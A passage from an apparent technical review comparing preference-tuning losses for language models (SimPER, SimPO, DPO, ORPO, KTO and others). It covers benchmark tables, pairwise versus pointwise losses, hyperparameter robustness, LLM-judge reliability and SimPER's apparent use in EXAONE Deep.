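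ORPO has a weight on its comparison term but nothing that scales the log odds inside the logistic function. As a second change, Gorbatovski and colleagues multiplied the log odds by a beta and tuned it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate by another 3.5 points, and the best beta was 0.5 instead of the implicit 1. SimPER also has an implicit beta of 1, so this result is a reason to try other values there too.

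Losses without a reference model needed a reasonable amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. When SFT used only 1 to 5 per cent of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did better than SimPO and ORPO. At 10 per cent, or about 21,000 examples, all the losses reached at least 95 per cent of their full-data score. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the hyperparameters chosen for the fully fine-tuned model, so unsuitable settings could explain some of the weakness at 1 to 5 per cent.

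### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

In the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the main dividing line was not the reference model. It ran between pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses, and pointwise losses, which push each response towards a high or low score of its own. These are the Arena-Hard results on Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

| Loss | Type | Reference model | Score |
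|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | no | 21.5 |
| ORPO without SFT term | pairwise | no | 20.9 |
| IPO | pairwise | yes | 19.1 |
| DPO | pairwise | yes | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | yes | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | yes | 15.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | yes | 15.1 |
| ASFT | pointwise | no | 13.5 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, and the same happened on Mistral 7B. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the pairwise-pointwise split gave the largest difference on every chat measure for the Llama model (p = 1/70, or 0.014). Results on the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

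SimPER wasn't among the eight, but by this definition it is pointwise, since its loss is a sum of two terms that don't interact. APO-Zero comes closest to it in form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}}=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)-\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward. SimPER has the same form, with inverse perplexity in place of $\sigma(\hat r)$. Both losses subtract one bounded score from another, without taking the logarithm of the difference.

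Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. The training signal from a pairwise loss fades once the chosen response scores far enough above the rejected one, but a pointwise loss can keep raising the chosen response's score without improving the ranking. They expect this to matter on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither type of loss does well on very hard ones.

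SimPER fits this description, although Xiao and colleagues consider its lasting push on the chosen response an advantage. Both views could be right if the extra push reduces chat quality somewhat but preserves other abilities, but that would not explain why SimPER's published chat scores are higher than SimPO's.

The evidence against pointwise losses is also weaker for SimPER than the table suggests. APO-Zero trails DPO by only 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and unlike SimPER it keeps the reference model and does not normalise by length. Classing Cal-DPO as pointwise is debatable, because it includes DPO's pairwise comparison as well as two terms that pull each reward towards a target. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same ordering when they gave pairwise and pointwise losses AlphaPO's reward, which is closer to SimPER's. Testing SimPER directly in their set-up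 would give stronger evidence than these indirect comparisons.

### Performance away from the best settings

A developer who can afford only a few runs needs to know how a loss performs with settings that are merely reasonable. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, spent roughly 86,000 GPU hours on this question. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on safety preferences from SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from a different dataset, with a reward model as judge. They compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which they introduce as their own proposal. The table converts their relative figures for the best settings into absolute ones, and adds the KL divergence per token:

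| | DPO | Length-normalised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward score | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen response | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Wins against the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Mean length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

At their best, the three losses perform similarly. SimPO's answers beat DPO's in 51.1 per cent of direct comparisons and lost in 47.5 per cent. Per token, SimPO drifts from the SFT model about as much as DPO does, even though it has no reference model, and length-normalised DPO drifts least. SimPO's total divergence is lower than DPO's because it is summed over tokens and SimPO's answers are shorter.

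The losses differed more in performance when the settings were worse. At the 75th percentile of its runs, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3 per cent, and many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore recommend SimPO as a starting point, with beta at 1.0 or 1.5 and gamma near 1.2, and length-normalised DPO where drift could damage other abilities. The finding is more credible because they recommend SimPO ahead of their own loss.

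The result depends on which settings were averaged, though. DPO's beta ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, whereas SimPO's ranged from 1.0 to 2.5. A loss will seem more robust if its search stays close to values that worked in an earlier paper. Ahrabian and colleagues say that they extended the ranges until performance levelled off or became erratic, but DPO's range was still much wider. Answers were also limited to 256 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about long responses.

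Çağatan and Akgün reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ahrabian and colleagues about learning rates. In their summarisation runs with a small Pythia model, SimPO already overoptimised at $10^{-6}$. Ahrabian and colleagues used a much larger model and safety questions, searched learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$, and still found SimPO the more robust loss.

The summarisation runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the task is part of the explanation. On Reddit posts, SimPO's best learning rate was $3\times10^{-7}$, the lowest they tried, compared with $7\times10^{-7}$ for DPO. On UltraFeedback with the same 3-billion-parameter model, the best rates were $7\times10^{-7}$ for SimPO and $10^{-6}$ for DPO. On Mistral, the best rate was the same for both methods. SimPO thus seems to need a learning rate that is the same as DPO's or lower, so a developer who reuses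 DPO's rate may get a poor result.

### How far to trust small gaps

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on a language model as judge. The choice of test questions is the easiest source of error to estimate. For the 8-billion-parameter models in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the standard deviation is about 0.8 points for length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 to 1.3 for raw ones, and Arena-Hard's 95 per cent interval extends about 1.9 points either way. If the errors of two models are independent, a gap has to exceed these values before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

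| Measure | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | about 2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | about 3.5 |
| Arena-Hard | about 2.7 |

SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 passes this test in both Meng and colleagues' and Yuan and colleagues' experiments. The 2.5-point lead on Arena-Hard just misses it. The thresholds apply only to comparisons within one study. Scores for the same loss and starting model differed by up to 8.7 points between studies, so a difference of a few points between two papers means almost nothing.

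Using another judge can also change the order. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, had both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 grade the same losses on MT-Bench. They propose a regret-based loss called RePO, which is unrelated to the ReLU loss of that name, and a variant for data whose source model is unknown. The table shows part of their results:

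| Model | Loss | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | DPO | 6.00 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | KTO | 6.92 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | Regret-based RePO | 6.88 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3, 4B | DPO | 6.79 | 5.74 |
| Qwen3, 4B | KTO | 8.22 | 6.93 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Regret-based RePO, variant | 8.18 | 6.97 |

GPT-5.1 gave lower grades throughout, and on both models it reversed the order of KTO and the regret-based loss, which were never more than about 0.1 points apart. Both judges scored DPO at least half a point behind. SimPER's 0.2-point lead over SimPO on MT-Bench is much closer in size to the gap between KTO and the regret-based loss than to DPO's deficit. Both judges are OpenAI models and may share preferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges or with people.

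Such differences are unstable in small models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scored several losses in the eight categories that MT-Bench uses. On Llama-3.2-3B, SimPO averaged 6.62 and DPO 6.45, compared with 6.33 before preference training. On SmolLM-3B, both losses lowered the average slightly, SimPO to 4.59 and DPO to 4.70. ORPO scored the same as DPO on SmolLM but fell to 2.12 on Llama, with low scores in every category. A drop that large looks like a failed training run, which a different learning rate might well have prevented.

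A judge's bias distorts a comparison between two losses only if the trained models differ in the feature the judge favors. If the judge favors headings and lists, and both models use them equally often, the bias mostly cancels. Models trained with SimPO and DPO write responses of different lengths. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this, but not for differences in layout or tone. A lead of several points can therefore recur on new questions with the same judge and still reflect presentation more than content.

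Some disagreements are too large for any of these errors to explain. On the Qwen3 models, KTO beat DPO by 11 and 19 points in length-controlled win rate. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, KTO never beat DPO, and on Mistral-Base it was almost 10 points behind. Kim and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen models, trained only the adapters they added, and used about 16,000 pairs written by other Qwen models. Yuan and colleagues used about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and started from either an SFT model or a model already tuned to follow instructions. The setups differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the results show that a ranking of losses from one recipe may not hold in another.

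### SimPER in EXAONE Deep

LG AI Research appears to have used SimPER to train EXAONE Deep, a released family of reasoning models with 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that LG used 1.6 million examples for SFT, 20,000 for preference training and 10,000 for online reinforcement learning. For the preference step, the survey cites a method that Xiao and colleagues published in 2025, which is probably SimPER.

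If LG used SimPER, the loss has worked in a model four times as large as any in its original experiments, and on long chains of reasoning instead of chat answers. That is useful evidence that it can run at this scale without ruining a model, but not that it is better than the alternatives. The two smaller models outperformed others of similar size and the largest was competitive with the leading ones, but preference data made up just over 1 per cent of the training examples. According to the survey, LG gives no detail on how much the preference step improved performance.

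SimPER's good results on arithmetic would be a sensible reason to choose it for a reasoning model. Other developers in the same survey chose DPO for their reasoning models. One project trained on pairs that used a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, as the chosen response and the policy's own wrong solution as the rejected one. Another project, RedStar, found DPO more effective than PPO at improving reasoning.

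SimPER could be less effective on pairs that combine another model's correct solution with the policy's own mistake, because its training signal from a chosen response is weak when the policy assigns that response a low probability. Sampling both solutions from the policy would reduce the problem, but this works only on questions that the policy already sometimes answers correctly.
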